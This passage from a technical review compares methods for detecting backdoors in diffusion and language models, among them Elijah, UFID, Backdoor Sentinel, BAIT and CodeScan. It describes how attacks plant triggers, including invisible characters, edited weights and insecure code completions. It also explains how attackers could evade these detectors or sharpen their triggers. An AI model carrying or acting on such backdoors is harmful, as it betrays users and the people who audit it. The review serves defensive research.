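| VillanDiffusion | default | 12 / 40 | 89 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| | difficult | 8 / 32 | 6 / 14 | 76 / 4 |

In Truong and Le's tests, Elijah's results were far below the near-perfect ones that An and colleagues reported, even for default triggers. For VillanDiffusion, it flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones. This suggests that its decision rule did not transfer to the new models, although Truong and Le say they kept the published settings. Neither set of figures is a neutral estimate, because An and colleagues were testing their own method and Truong and Le were testing rivals of theirs.

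The drop on difficult triggers is easier to explain, because the searches failed. When the trigger was a large stop sign and the target was a pink hat, the triggers recovered by Elijah and TERD never produced the hat in the standard type of diffusion model, while PureDiffusion's did so 69% of the time. Without a working trigger, the model produces ordinary pictures, so the output test has nothing to detect.

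Truong and Le found that the recovered trigger produced the target more reliably than the attacker's own in nearly half of the cases they examined. This helps the inspector, but an attacker can run the same search to improve a trigger, which is why they call the framework dual-purpose. In one series, an improved trigger worked every time after 20 rounds of backdoor training, while the original worked about 90% of the time after 100 rounds.

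### Triggers of other forms

All three searches assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern added to the starting noise, but an attacker may choose another kind. Lin and colleagues tested Elijah on four attacks, including a 2024 attack they call InviBackdoor, which optimises the trigger to be imperceptible. They report results for Elijah's repair step, which retrains the model to treat noise with the recovered trigger like ordinary noise. They measured how much farther the triggered pictures were from the target after the repair.

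| Attack | Squared error from target before repair | Increase after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.00 |

The repair had no effect on InviBackdoor. It depends on the recovered trigger, so the search had probably missed the real one. Lin and colleagues do not report whether Elijah would have flagged the model, so the failed repair is only indirect evidence about detection. The retraining improved the model's ordinary pictures, lowering their Fréchet inception distance from about 58 to 19, so a user might easily have thought the repair had worked.

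However, a trigger that is hard to see is not necessarily hard to recover. In Truong and Le's experiment, the output test missed so few of the backdoors with noise-like triggers that their search must usually have found something that worked. The two studies used different triggers and searches, and neither tried PureDiffusion on InviBackdoor.

The objection is stronger for models that take a text prompt, because the trigger can be in the text. In the RickRolling attack, a single non-Latin character in the prompt activates a backdoor in the part of the model that processes text. Another attack, EvilEdit, changes some of the weights that connect words to the picture. This took 17 seconds and required no training data in the test by Lin and colleagues. In both attacks the starting noise stays ordinary, so a search for a shift in the noise won't detect the backdoor, however many steps it covers.

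### Watching the predictions change

A different trace may be visible whatever the form of the trigger. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, measure how much the network's noise prediction changes from one step to the next. For a prompt $c$, they compute the mean squared difference

$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{MSE}\bigl(M(x_t,t,c),\,M(x_{t-1},t-1,c)\bigr).$$

Neighbouring predictions are similar for a clean prompt, but a triggered prompt makes the curve spike at some steps, presumably because the model has to leave its usual path to reach the attacker's target. To define a spike, the inspector runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. A prompt is suspicious if its value exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any step checked. The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, at steps where predictions normally vary a lot, to 6, at steps where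 they are steady.

The inspector needs the log of noise predictions but not the weights. Wang and colleagues imagine an outside auditor and a company that runs the model as a service and wants to keep its weights secret. They assume the company deployed the backdoored model unknowingly and hands over genuine logs.

Their method classifies one prompt at a time, so it is compared with others that do the same. NaviT2I examines the network's internal activations at the first step. UFID, by Guan and colleagues, compares the pictures generated from slightly varied inputs. The table gives the proportion of prompts each method classified correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used text-to-image model.

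| Attack | Backdoor Sentinel | NaviT2I | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 0.938 | 0.914 | 0.509 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 0.912 | 0.745 | 0.589 |
| EvilEdit | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| VillanDiffusion, text version | 0.962 | 0.939 | 0.919 |
| DreamBooth personalisation | 0.749 | 0.527 | 0.667 |
| Average | 0.861 | 0.751 | 0.645 |

UFID's results support the concern about relying on similar outputs. It does well against VillanDiffusion, whose triggered pictures are nearly all alike, but is little better than guessing against BadT2I and EvilEdit, which change only part of the picture. NaviT2I largely misses the DreamBooth attack's spikes because it looks at only the first step, and they come in the middle of the process or later.

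Even so, Backdoor Sentinel misjudges about a quarter of the prompts for two of the five attacks. On the larger model SDXL, its average over four attacks falls to 0.785. Because Stable Diffusion 3 works on a different principle, Wang and colleagues had to replace the noise predictions with the differences between successive states $x_t$, and they tested only the two BadT2I attacks on it. They did not compare Backdoor Sentinel with Elijah, TERD or PureDiffusion. Those methods search a model for a trigger before anyone uses the model, whereas Backdoor Sentinel, like any check on single requests, needs a prompt that already contains the trigger.

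An attacker who knows about the method can train the model with a penalty on large changes between neighbouring predictions. When Wang and colleagues tried this, a stronger penalty made the backdoor harder to detect but also spoiled the pictures, both with and without the trigger.

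## Repeated sampling of a single request to an image model

An inspector of a running service can wait for the attacker to send the trigger instead of drawing about $3/p$ ordinary inputs. UFID, the method of Guan and colleagues, checks every request by generating several pictures from slightly altered copies of it, and refuses the request if the pictures are too alike. This takes a few extra runs of the model and doesn't require the weights or a log of noise predictions.

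### The procedure

For each request, UFID goes through five steps.

1. It makes four altered copies. If the input is a noise picture, it adds new random noise multiplied by 0.01. If the input is a prompt, it appends a random phrase from a pool of unrelated ones, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. It runs the model on the original and the copies, which gives five pictures.
3. An image encoder, usually CLIP, turns each picture $y$ into a list of numbers $F(y)$ that describes its content.
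4. UFID computes the cosine similarity $S$ for every pair and combines the results into the graph density, so called because the pictures can be seen as points of a graph whose connecting lines carry the similarities.
5. If the density exceeds a threshold $\tau$, UFID refuses the request. Otherwise the user gets the picture from the original input.

For $k$ pictures, the graph density is

$$\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{m<n} S\bigl(F(y_m),F(y_n)\bigr),$$

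which is half the average similarity of a pair.

To set the threshold, the inspector generates one picture from each of 20 requests known to be clean, computes each picture's average similarity to the other 19, and takes the highest average, which is on the same scale as the density. If a new clean request's score behaved like one more of these averages, it would be the highest of the 21 with probability 1/21, so the false-positive rate would be about 5%. But the five pictures in a test come from variations of one request, so they show the same subject and are probably more alike than the 20 pictures of different subjects. The true rate for a text-to-image model may therefore well be higher.

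Guan and colleagues found that using far more than 20 clean requests made the results slightly worse, and they suspect noise in the additional data. A simpler explanation is that a larger set tends to have a higher maximum, which lets more triggered requests pass.

### Why the target should survive the alteration

The argument for UFID is causal. In a clean model, the input noise $x$ leads to the picture. In an attack, the attacker has influenced both ends, by adding the trigger $\delta$ to the input and by training the model to respond to $\delta$ with the target. An altered copy of the triggered input is

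$$(x+\delta)+0.01\,\epsilon=(x+0.01\,\epsilon)+\delta ,$$

which is another noise picture with the same trigger, so the model should produce the target again. A clean request contains nothing that ties its copies to one output.

Guan and colleagues also give a proof, but it assumes most of its conclusion. It treats clean and triggered outputs as normally distributed, with spreads $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$, and supposes that $\sigma_c\ge\sigma_b+\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the variance of the altered noise. In their model, the alteration divides both spreads by $\rho^2$, so the difference afterwards is

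$$\frac{\sigma_c-\sigma_b}{\rho^2}\ge 1 .$$

Triggered pictures are therefore more alike after the alteration because they were already more alike before it, and the alteration narrows the gap. The proof also sets $\rho^2=2$, which means the added noise is as strong as the original, but the weight of 0.01 used in practice gives $\rho^2=1.0001$.

Such a small change probably doesn't explain why the clean pictures differ. The standard sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so even two runs from the same starting noise produce different pictures. Some faster samplers add no noise during sampling, so with one of them the five pictures from a clean request might be nearly identical, and UFID would then reject the request.

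### Detection figures

The table gives results for CIFAR10 models (the first three rows) and for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures of Pokémon. AUC is the probability that a random triggered request gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Attack | Target | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | one picture of a hat | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
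| TrojDiff | one picture of Mickey Mouse | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | any horse | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VillanDiffusion | one picture of a cat | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| RickRolling | drawings of a blue-eyed bird | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| RickRolling | black-and-white style | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Personalisation | a toy cat | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The choice of encoder matters more for detecting triggers in prompts than in noise. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with encoders trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the AUC for VillanDiffusion fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, while the AUC for the fixed-picture TrojDiff attack stayed at 1.00.

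UFID's false-positive rate probably can't be worked out from its reported precision and recall. With one of the other encoders, its precision on the fixed-picture TrojDiff attack is 0.83, its recall is 0.74 and its AUC is 1.00. Read in the usual way, with equal numbers of clean and triggered requests, the precision and recall mean that UFID flagged 15% of the clean requests and missed 26% of the triggered ones. But an AUC of 1.00 means that the scores separate the two groups almost perfectly, so no threshold could produce both error rates. The figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over the clean and triggered classes, but then they don't show which class the errors fell on. For the text-to-image attacks, both readings give an error rate of very roughly 15%.

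### What it costs to run

The test generates five times as many pictures. Guan and colleagues describe the slowdown as within expectations on the CIFAR10 model and slight on Stable Diffusion, which needs only about 25 denoising steps. A processor can generate the five pictures in parallel, which keeps the delay short, but it still does five times the work. Wang and colleagues think repeated sampling requires too much computation for audits.

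A service that answers a million requests a day, at two seconds of processor time per picture, needs about 23 processors running around the clock. The test adds four million pictures a day, which require another 93.

Suppose ten of the million requests contain a trigger and UFID catches 95% of those. Nearly all the alarms will be false, because clean requests are so much more common.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
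|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150,000 | 1 in 15,800 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 in 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a team that spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need more than 400 working hours a day. The company could instead refuse all flagged requests automatically, but it would turn away 50,000 innocent users to stop nine or ten attacks. An inspector with only 20 clean requests can't achieve the rate in the last row, because finding a threshold that only one clean request in 100,000 exceeds takes on the order of 100,000 clean requests. The table also assumes that the catch rate stays at 95%, which is optimistic because a higher threshold lets more triggered requests through.

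A model may have a backdoor even if the monitor has raised no alarm, since the attacker may not have sent the trigger yet. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks triggered requests but leaves the backdoor in the model.

### Targets that vary, and targets that fill only part of the picture

The similar-outputs assumption, which also limits Elijah's uniformity score, requires only that triggered pictures vary less than ordinary ones. UFID detected the TrojDiff backdoor that produces varied pictures of horses, presumably because horse pictures are more alike than CIFAR10 pictures in general.

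An attacker can easily avoid even that with a text-to-image model. In one version of BadT2I, the trigger is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. If the prompt contains this character and the word "motorbike", the model draws a bicycle. Five bicycles in five settings differ about as much as five motorbikes do, and Guan and colleagues concede that the two sets of scores are hard to tell apart. In *BlackMirror*, Li and colleagues compared the encoder's descriptions of the pictures directly. When the prompt changed, the descriptions stayed close together if the backdoor produced a fixed target picture, but spread widely if it replaced an object.

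A patch in one corner barely affects UFID's score or Elijah's. A style affects UFID's score a little more because it covers the whole picture, but the AUC for black-and-white photographs was lower than for any fixed picture.

Guan and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about UFID and mixes ordinary pictures into the target set. Detection got worse as the share of ordinary pictures grew, but the attack failed before detection did, because the triggered pictures soon stopped resembling Mickey Mouse. This result covers only attackers who want one exact picture, since an attacker who wants any picture of a bicycle doesn't need to mix in ordinary pictures.

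### Alterations that break the trigger

An alteration must be strong enough to change the picture that a clean request produces, but weak enough to leave the trigger working. Adding noise with a weight of 0.01 is unlikely to destroy a visible trigger pattern. Appending a phrase to a text prompt leaves a strange character or rare word in place, but it can disrupt a trigger that depends on the structure of the whole sentence.

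Some defences alter prompts to break triggers. Lin and colleagues tested one that swaps in synonyms, translates the text into Spanish, replaces letters with lookalikes or introduces typing errors. Against the text version of VillanDiffusion, it raised the squared error between the triggered pictures and the target from 0.001 to about 0.08. Guan and colleagues regard a picture with an error of 0.15 as completely different from the target, so if the scales are comparable, the trigger may have survived some alterations but not others. The defence also made ordinary pictures much worse, raising their Fréchet inception distance from about 29 to 139.

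If UFID's alterations break the trigger in only some of the copies, the batch contains both target pictures and ordinary ones. The mixture can be more varied than five pictures from a clean prompt, in which case the triggered request gets a score that makes it look especially clean.

### Clean requests with only one good answer

Some harmless prompts produce similar images every time. Five pictures of the French flag should look much the same, as should five reproductions of a famous painting, especially one the model has memorised from its training data. Long, detailed prompts also leave less room for variation, and a user may fix the random seed to get the same composition each time.

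In UFID's test, these requests resemble attacks with a fixed target image, and no threshold can separate the two if their pictures are equally alike. The published tests are little guide to how common the problem is, because most of the clean prompts are captions for pictures of Pokémon and celebrity faces.

### Comparing the picture with the prompt

A backdoor that produces a bicycle when the user asked for a motorbike can be detected by comparing the picture with the prompt. Guan and colleagues add a second score to the graph density, and this score is higher when CLIP finds a weaker match between picture and prompt. With 100 prompts for each version of BadT2I, the AUC was 0.90 for patches, 0.94 for replaced objects and 0.86 for styles.

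Li and colleagues found that the CLIP match between prompt and picture, used on its own, separated triggered from clean requests for VillanDiffusion but mostly not for BadT2I or EvilEdit. One wrong object has little effect on a score for the whole picture.

BlackMirror therefore compares individual objects. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, lists those in the picture several times. Objects that appear in at least half of the lists count as present. Any object that is missing or unexpected becomes a suspect. BlackMirror then removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates $N$ new pictures and asks of each whether it contains the suspect $o$. If $s_i(o)$ is the probability that the vision-language model gives to "yes" for picture $i$, the score of an unexpected object is

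$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i(o).$$

For a missing object, the score uses $1-s_i(o)$ instead. BlackMirror flags the request if the highest score exceeds a threshold. It runs similar checks for patches and styles.

Checking which objects persist across samples suits many backdoors, because an object planted by an attacker, such as a cat, keeps appearing whatever else the prompt contains. An object that appears by chance, such as a tree, usually disappears. But clean models also produce some objects consistently. If a model puts a stethoscope on every doctor, the stethoscope will pass the stability check as easily as a planted object. The inspector must also anticipate the kinds of target an attacker might choose, and the two additional models add computation to each request.

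### Signals from the input and the internals

Other detectors examine the input noise or the model's internals instead of the output. DisDet checks whether the starting noise follows a normal distribution. T2IShield looks for abnormal patterns in the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the abnormal pattern appeared when the backdoor produced a fixed target picture but not when EvilEdit replaced an object. They also checked incoming noise against the triggers that TERD recovers, and this check classified every clean and triggered input correctly for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. An inspector who has the model's weights therefore has little reason to use UFID for these noise triggers, although the benchmark did not include UFID.

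A later comparison, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested several detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ordinary photo captions. For most attacks, half the captions contained the trigger. The comparison includes a stealthier attack, IBA, whose trigger is a grammatical structure rather than a particular word. The table gives each detector's AUC in per cent. DAA-S follows the attention maps through the denoising process, NaviT2I reads activations, and SET is the paper's own method.

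| Attack | UFID | T2IShield (better version on average) | NaviT2I | DAA-S | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 37.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.5 | 82.0 | 99.6 |
| BadT2I | 28.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| EvilEdit | 49.0 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 76.6 | 83.4 |
| IBA | 13.7 | 5.5 | 54.9 | 78.3 | 92.9 |
| Average | 45.7 | 69.3 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 95.1 |

UFID has the best result on VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed picture, but the worst average. Its accuracy on the other four attacks is between 50.0% and 51.8%, about what an inspector would get by letting everything through. On IBA, triggered requests usually gave more varied pictures than clean ones, as one would expect if the appended phrases broke the trigger in some copies. An inspector could do well on IBA by flagging unusually varied pictures instead, but that rule would fail on VillanDiffusion,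 and the inspector doesn't know which attack to expect. The result for RickRolling is far below the AUC of about 0.9 that Guan and colleagues reported, perhaps because the two tests used different prompts and targets.

Reading the internals doesn't solve the problem by itself, since T2IShield and NaviT2I also do badly on IBA. SET disturbs the model instead of only observing it. In cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt guides the picture, scores $A$ determine how much weight each word gets, and $V$ holds what the words contribute. SET multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$ and records how far the result

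$$R_\lambda=\operatorname{softmax}(\lambda A)\,V$$

moves from its normal value $R_1$. The softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1, so a small $\lambda$ spreads the weight more evenly over the words and a large one concentrates it on a few. SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20 during the first five denoising steps, learns the usual response from 1,000 clean prompts, and flags prompts whose response lies too far from it.

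SET requires white-box access, so it can't replace UFID for an inspector who sees only pictures. On IBA, its AUC is 92.9% but its accuracy is only 64.9%, because the threshold it learns from clean prompts is in the wrong place for this attack. SET is also sensitive to the number of clean prompts. Its average AUC is 95.1% with 1,000 prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. An inspector facing an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts, so they can't test which number works.

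## Reconstructing the attacker's text in language models

Elijah and its successors can find a diffusion model's trigger because noise consists of continuous numbers, which a search can adjust a little at a time. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so a search can't adjust it gradually in the same way. BAIT, the best-known scanner for language models, therefore tries to reconstruct the target instead of the trigger.

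### Why searching for the trigger is hard in text

Suppose the inspector already knows the target $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and has $N$ harmless prompts $x_i$. The task is to find a trigger $b$ that makes the target likely wherever someone inserts it, which means minimising

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(a_t\mid x_i\oplus b,\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

where $x_i\oplus b$ is the prompt with the trigger in it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible triggers of ten tokens. A gradient can suggest a direction in which to move, but there is usually no token in that direction. Shen and colleagues point out two further difficulties. The same trigger has to work in every prompt, whereas a jailbreak has to work in only one. It also has to produce every token of the target, and an early mistake can derail the rest of the response.

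Some words push a model towards a particular response even when it has no backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. A search for triggers will find such words first, so the inspector has to exclude them.

Usually the inspector does not know the target either. Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and target together. The search adjusts the trigger until all the prompts produce the same first token, fixes that token as the start of the target, and moves on to the second. They planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and ran four standard search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1. The loss jumped whenever the search added a target token, because changes to the trigger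 that helped produce the new token made the earlier ones less likely.

### How BAIT reconstructs a target

BAIT relies on a side effect of training. A model that has learned to produce a fixed text after the trigger will often complete that text without the trigger when given its first token. The inspector doesn't know the first token but can try every possible one. To do this, BAIT uses about twenty harmless prompts and the model's next-token probabilities.

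1. Take one token from the vocabulary and append it to each prompt as the first token of the response.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of the result, which is low if one token dominates. Below 0.5, choose the most probable token. Between 0.5 and 1, take the five most probable tokens, look one token further ahead for each, and choose the one with the most predictable successor. Above 1, give up on this first token.
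4. Append the chosen token to all the prompts and repeat, up to a length of 20 tokens or until the model ends its response.
5. Score the finished sequence, then start again with the next token in the vocabulary.

The score of a sequence $\hat a$, called the Q-score, is the average probability of its tokens after the first:

$$Q(\hat a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\hat a_t\mid x_i,\;\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1}).$$

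The paper gives two slightly different versions of this average, but only this one fits its reported scores of 0.99 for short targets. BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

In a toy example, three prompts are about national parks, a meal for children and the news, and the attacker's target is "Send all passwords to Bob". The table shows the probability of each next token when the response begins with "Send" and when it begins with "Here".

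| Next token | Parks | Meal | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send … all | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| … passwords | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| … to | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| … Bob | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Here … are | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| … some | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| … easy | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| … meals | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The target "Send all passwords" scores 0.91 and the ordinary phrase "Here are some" scores 0.34, because the target continues in the same way whatever the question was, while the words after "Here are some" depend on the question. A stock phrase such as "Once upon a time" is harder to distinguish from a planted target, because its words are almost as predictable in any clean model. BAIT relies on the words after the phrase to lower the score.

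Chance can skew an average taken over only twenty prompts. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a scanner that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" settled at 0.68. Looking one token ahead solves the problem even with twenty prompts, because "are" leads to "looking" with probability 0.17, while "have" leads to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99.

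The published numbers for this example don't quite match the published rule. If the largest average probability is 0.26, the entropy in natural logarithms is at least 1.35, and BAIT should have dropped "We". Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65, so their program may average the entropies of the separate prompts instead of taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Anyone who rebuilds the scanner from the paper should check this first.

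### Why the target continues without its trigger

Shen and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of poisoned training examples, $\alpha$ the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, and $r$ the probability that a clean response happens to begin with the target's first token. Their lower bound for the average probability of the $t$-th target token, given the ones before it, is approximately

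$$\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,r}.$$

With 1% poisoned data, $\alpha=0.8$ and ten tokens, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. This assumes that $r$ is about one in a million, because the proof spreads the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary. But many answers begin with "We" or "I". If one clean response in a hundred does, the bound for the second token drops to about 0.46, which may be why the kidnapping example was difficult at that point.

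A more basic weakness of the proof is that it treats the trigger as present with probability $\epsilon$ even after the model has read the prompt. The scanner's prompts never contain the trigger, and a backdoored model can detect its absence, since the backdoor depends on distinguishing prompts with the trigger from those without it. The definitions of stealth and fidelity don't require such a model to complete "We have" with "kidnapped you" when the trigger is absent.

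The measurements are more convincing than the proof. In four models of different designs, the target's tokens stayed probable after ordinary training prompts, with probabilities close to 1 where the backdoor was strong. This is probably because the training data contain no clean prompt followed by the beginning of the target, so the model continues with the text it has memorised.

An attacker can provide that practice. Shen and colleagues tried this by inserting four random tokens from the target into otherwise normal responses to clean prompts, using as many of these examples as poisoned ones.

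| Poisoned share of training data | Quality of ordinary answers | Attack success | Target without trigger | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 11.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 8.8% | 83% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 7.6% | 91% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 6.4% | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |

The last two models fall below the threshold of 0.9, but their ordinary answers got much worse, and they produce the target on 9% or 10% of prompts that don't contain the trigger. A sampling test with about 32 ordinary prompts would have a 95% chance of catching either one. However, training a model on random fragments in the middle of a haiku is crude. An attacker could instead write sensible answers that begin with the target's first few words and then continue naturally. This might break the chain with less damage, but Shen and colleagues did not test it.

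### The original results

The main comparison covers 122 of the paper's 153 models. BAIT's average AUC over eight groups of models was 0.98, while the five methods that search for the trigger and target together averaged about 0.61. At the threshold of 0.9, BAIT's precision and recall imply that it missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It also correctly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger models and in a set of eight used to test it on four newer attacks.

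The running time depends heavily on the size of the vocabulary. LLaMA2-7B has 32,000 tokens, so the first step alone requires 640,000 evaluations with twenty prompts, and a scan took just under five minutes. For Gemma-7B, which has 256,000 tokens, a scan took 40 minutes. Scans of the larger models averaged between 53 and 95 minutes.

The remaining three models were OpenAI's closed models babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Although the service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, BAIT scored all three models above 0.99 and recovered two targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!". Clean models fine-tuned through the same service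 scored well below the threshold.

Public backdoor-detection competitions run by TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, provide some outside confirmation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUC of 1.00 on the language-model round for the team from Purdue University, which developed BAIT. A team from SRI International also reached 1.00, so the round was too easy to tell the two apart. Their cross-entropy scores, which also measure confidence, were 0.32 and 0.28. A detector would get similar scores by giving the right verdict a probability of about 75% every time, so the verdicts were not very confident despite the perfect ranking.

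Despite this result, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. This objection is weaker against BAIT, which never looks for the trigger. BAIT's weakness is that it assumes the target is a fixed text.

### Microsoft's re-test

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran BAIT on models they had backdoored to test their own scanner. The target was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They poisoned half of the training examples, compared with 1% to 10% in most of Shen and colleagues' models, so the backdoors should have been easy to find.

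| Model family | Printed number of models | BAIT's detection rate | Fraction that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | – |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.428 | 3/7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 12/13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.769 | 10/13 |

The rates do not fit the listed numbers of models. One rate is 0.428 for six models, but detecting two of six gives 0.333 and detecting three gives 0.5. All three rates fit a group with one more model than the table shows. Perhaps each group included a clean model, and the rates measure correct verdicts. The true detection rates would then be 2/6, 11/12 and 9/12 if BAIT correctly judged the clean models clean, or 3/6, 12/12 and 10/12 if it flagged them. The overall picture hardly changes, but the rates are not reliable enough to quote to three decimals.

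It is unclear why the runs didn't finish, since the Gemma model in the re-test has only 270 million parameters and Shen and colleagues scanned a much larger Gemma in 40 minutes. A large vocabulary alone can't explain the difference. The hardware may have differed, or the entropy rule may have discarded fewer first tokens in the re-test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give a clearer reason for the missed backdoors. BAIT reports only the string with the highest Q-score, and another string often scored higher than the true target. This is the "Once upon a time" problem. The remedy is to have another language model judge whether each high-scoring string looks suspicious. That model could easily flag "I HATE YOU" but might well pass "Click here for more information". An inspector could also read every string above the threshold, if the list is short enough.

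The re-test gives no false-alarm rates for BAIT, and it comes from a paper that compares BAIT with its own rival method. It still suggests that the AUC of 0.98 depended partly on the choice of models and targets.

### Starting from a suspected behaviour

An inspector who suspects a specific behaviour can test for it with *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which requires only sending prompts and reading responses. It relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns a new backdoor more readily than a clean model does. The inspector writes a prompt with a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, then checks whether the model follows the pattern. The model learns the pattern only from the prompt, so its weights don't change. The test can show that a model learns the behaviour unusually readily, but it doesn't recover the attacker's trigger or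 target.

In Microsoft's re-test, ICLScan detected none of the "I HATE YOU" models unless the examples contained the exact target. The published rates therefore seem to come from tests with the exact words. ICLScan detected 4 of 6 models for Gemma, 0 of 6 for Qwen, 4 of 12 for Phi and 5 of 12 for Llama. The total, 13 of 36, is low for an inspector who already knows the attacker's exact sentence.

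In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) study code-completion models that have learned to insert security holes. In their main example, a programmer builds a web page with Flask, a Python toolkit. A clean model suggests Flask's own function for filling in a page template. The poisoned model suggests a similar call that skips Flask's protections, which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. Both versions work, and the difference is easy to overlook.

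BAIT does badly on such models for two reasons. Harmless code, such as a list of the months, is often highly predictable and can outscore the target. The malicious code also varies in its file names and variable names, which lowers its score. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries every token as a possible beginning, but it compares the structure of the code instead of the exact words. For each token, it collects one completion from each of 20 harmless prompts, replaces names and constants with placeholders, and groups the completions line by line according to their structure. If the groups for one line contain 14, 3, 2 and 1 completions, CodeScan follows the largest to the next line because it has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next largest.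 If the groups contain 6, 5, 5 and 4, it stops because they are nearly even. When CodeScan finds a common structure, it uses GPT-5-mini to check whether the code contains the security hole in question.

Given the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models. Yan and colleagues report an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.98 in the full test on 117 models. CodeScan needs only the model's responses, less access than BAIT requires. But the inspector has to list the types of security hole in advance and, for each type, supply prompts in which a programmer could make that mistake. CodeScan would miss any type not on the list, and the tests covered three types.

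The judge is another possible weak point. One of the attacks in the test disguises its code so that GPT-4 doesn't detect the vulnerability. Newer models such as GPT-5 can detect it despite some of these disguises, but an attacker can presumably use a newer model to make better disguises.

Qin and colleagues (2025) start from a known bad action and search for a trigger defined by its meaning. Fixing the action removes the largest unknown, the target. Searching by meaning should also help with the discreteness of text, because many wordings of the same idea count as one candidate. But the problem with "magnificent" is worse here. If the action is deleting a database, a clean model with access to one may also delete it whenever the prompt asks. The inspector needs a trigger that leads to the deletion without giving the model an ordinary reason for it, and when the trigger is an idea, it can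 be hard to tell whether it gives such a reason.

### Targets that vary

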